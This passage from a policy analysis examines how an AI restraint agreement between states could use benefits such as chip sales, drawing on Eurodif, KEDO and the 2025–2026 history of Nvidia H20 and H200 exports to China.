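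The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that, under the settlement, Iran's stake carried "no right to take enriched uranium" and no access to the technology. Iran could still collect a share of the profits, but France stopped those payments after the UN Security Council froze the assets of Iran's atomic energy organisation over the country's enrichment programme.

Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that they cannot rely on foreign fuel. When Russia offered Iran a joint enrichment plant on Russian soil if it gave up enrichment at home, Iran sent mixed signals. Arms Control Today suggests that the French experience may explain its reluctance. Citing Eurodif was also convenient, since a government that wanted the option of a bomb would have wanted its own enrichment plant anyway. But a contested cut-off can make a later offer less credible, even one from a different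 government.

French law alone governed Eurodif, while an agreement between Germany, the Netherlands and Britain governed Urenco, the other multinational enrichment company. Better terms might have narrowed the dispute: if the contract had let a partner pause its purchases and resume them later, for instance, the two sides would not have had to argue in 1991 about whether Iran still had a right to fuel after cancelling. A partner in an AI agreement will also change governments, so the agreement needs to specify what happens to the partner's share if one government withdraws and the next wants to return.

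### Nvidia's chips for China

American chip sales to China show how a supplier and a buyer behave when each is wary of depending on the other. They are not a cooperation dividend, though, because Beijing promised no restraint in return.

The United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In August, President Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15% of the revenue. Beijing effectively halted purchases around the same time. Chinese regulators also summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors, hidden features that would let outsiders interfere with the chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

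In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions that followed in January. Exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, and they could not reduce those customers' supply. Buyers had to pass security checks, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States. The US government took 25% through a tariff on the chips as they passed through the country.

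These terms reversed the usual arrangement, since the supplier's government charged for access instead of offering it as a reward. Chinese officials feared that someone could tamper with the chips during the detour through the United States. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that Beijing could see accepting the terms as accepting Washington's authority over supply chain rules.

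Chinese companies wanted far more of Nvidia's H200 chips than their government let in. They had ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each when customs officials told agents in January that the H200 could not enter the country, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). Later that month Beijing approved imports of more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that by May Washington had licensed about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government and Nvidia had not delivered any.

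An American official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had arrived in China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each, or 5% of the January approvals. China's planning agency still had to approve every purchase and wanted companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware calculated in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* that the roughly 500,000 chips Nvidia was holding for Chinese customers would need more electrical capacity than all of Hong Kong's data centres have.

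Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the January price, that would be at most about 89,000 chips, and some may not have reached the mainland, because about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped all shipments of these chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether it would resume.

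The announcement came a day after Washington's new limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted that it also came a week after the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had campaigned for the sales. Washington had not withdrawn its approval. Within a year, the American government, the Chinese government and Nvidia had each blocked the trade.

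Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China reliant on American technology. Huang warned that shutting American companies out would help their Chinese competitors, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in January that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes the fullest case. It argues that if AI progress has levelled off, a lead in chips won't bring a decisive advantage, so blocking sales only gives up the world's largest chip market. But the article's evidence of a plateau dates from February, and Epoch AI's index has since kept rising at about the same rate, so by the article's own reasoning the case for selling is now weaker.

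Opponents think the chips strengthen a rival that will replace them with its own chips anyway. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the H200 decision amounted to "literally handing away our advantage". Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan University, which thinks Beijing is unlikely to build essential computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers unstable. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 support this view, because they reserve most of the domestic market for Chinese chipmakers while letting a few companies fill urgent gaps.

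Both sides are partly right, because Chinese developers still need American chips. DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, and when Washington tightened the rules on renting chips abroad, Tencent's president said the change "sets everyone back in China", as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported. But that reliance gave Washington little lasting leverage, because the Chinese government accepted a shortage to avoid depending on American chips, even though Chinese companies wanted to buy far more. The sales would have prolonged China's reliance only if Beijing had let them grow large enough to displace Chinese chips, and it did not.

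A chip dividend in a restraint agreement would face the same difficulty, since the recipient decides how much to accept. Beijing would probably accept only as many chips as it could do without, so the threat of losing them would not deter a breach. The leader could persuade Beijing to accept more by offering the protections described above, especially a long notice period and reserve capacity in a third country. It would also have to stop charging for access.

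Chips are also slow to withdraw. If a chip lasts five years and the leader sends the same number every year, stopping deliveries removes only a fifth of the imported computing power in the first year. If the laggard catches up as fast as it does in Gan's model, a breakout would be over before the cut-off did much damage. A leader can end access to an AI model much faster, but that will make a recipient more reluctant to rely on it.

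### What the provider depends on

The provider can come to depend on the recipient too. Companies that sell to the partner lobby against stopping sales, as Nvidia did for years. Nvidia's exposure has since shrunk: the $2.4 billion was only 2% of its revenue for the quarter, whereas China once provided more than a fifth. A cut-off would therefore cost the United States less, which makes it more credible, but Washington also loses a commercial reason to hesitate before a wrongful one. Nvidia could still lose heavily on goods it made for one market, since the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the January price.

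The partner can hold anything the provider builds on its territory and use it as leverage. When KEDO suspended the reactor project, North Korea said it would "never allow" KEDO to remove the equipment and technical documents from the site, and it demanded compensation. A leader that built data centres in the partner's country would face the same risk.

Minerals give China the strongest counter-threat. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and industrial machines. In April 2025, it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan had to halt some production lines. In July, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the return of H20 chip sales was part of an agreement on rare-earth magnets. In November 2026, Chinese officials warned that further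 limits on chip exports would disrupt global supply chains.

The provider may also need other governments' consent to withdraw the dividend. South Korea and Japan were paying for North Korea's reactors, so Washington could not cancel them alone. An American chip dividend would rely on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. Sharing the decision slows a justified suspension but makes an impulsive one less likely.

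Most importantly, the provider needs the recipient to keep admitting inspectors. North Korea expelled them within weeks of losing its oil, and the outside world lost its best view of the reactor just as it restarted. A restraint agreement should therefore keep inspection separate from the dividend and require both sides to admit inspectors even during a suspension. The recipient might still expel them, but that would be a second and much more visible breach.

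Mutual dependence can protect the recipient from an unjustified cut-off. Suppose that stopping chip deliveries without cause would win Washington concessions worth 5 units in an unrelated dispute, and that Beijing could respond by withholding minerals worth 8. Washington would then gain nothing from the threat. But Beijing could also withhold the minerals if Washington stopped deliveries over a real breach, so Washington would lose 8 units by punishing Beijing and might choose not to. The agreement could allow Beijing to withhold minerals only after a panel had found the cut-off unjustified. A state in the middle of a breakout would probably ignore that rule, so Washington would need a mineral reserve large enough to outlast Beijing's retaliation.
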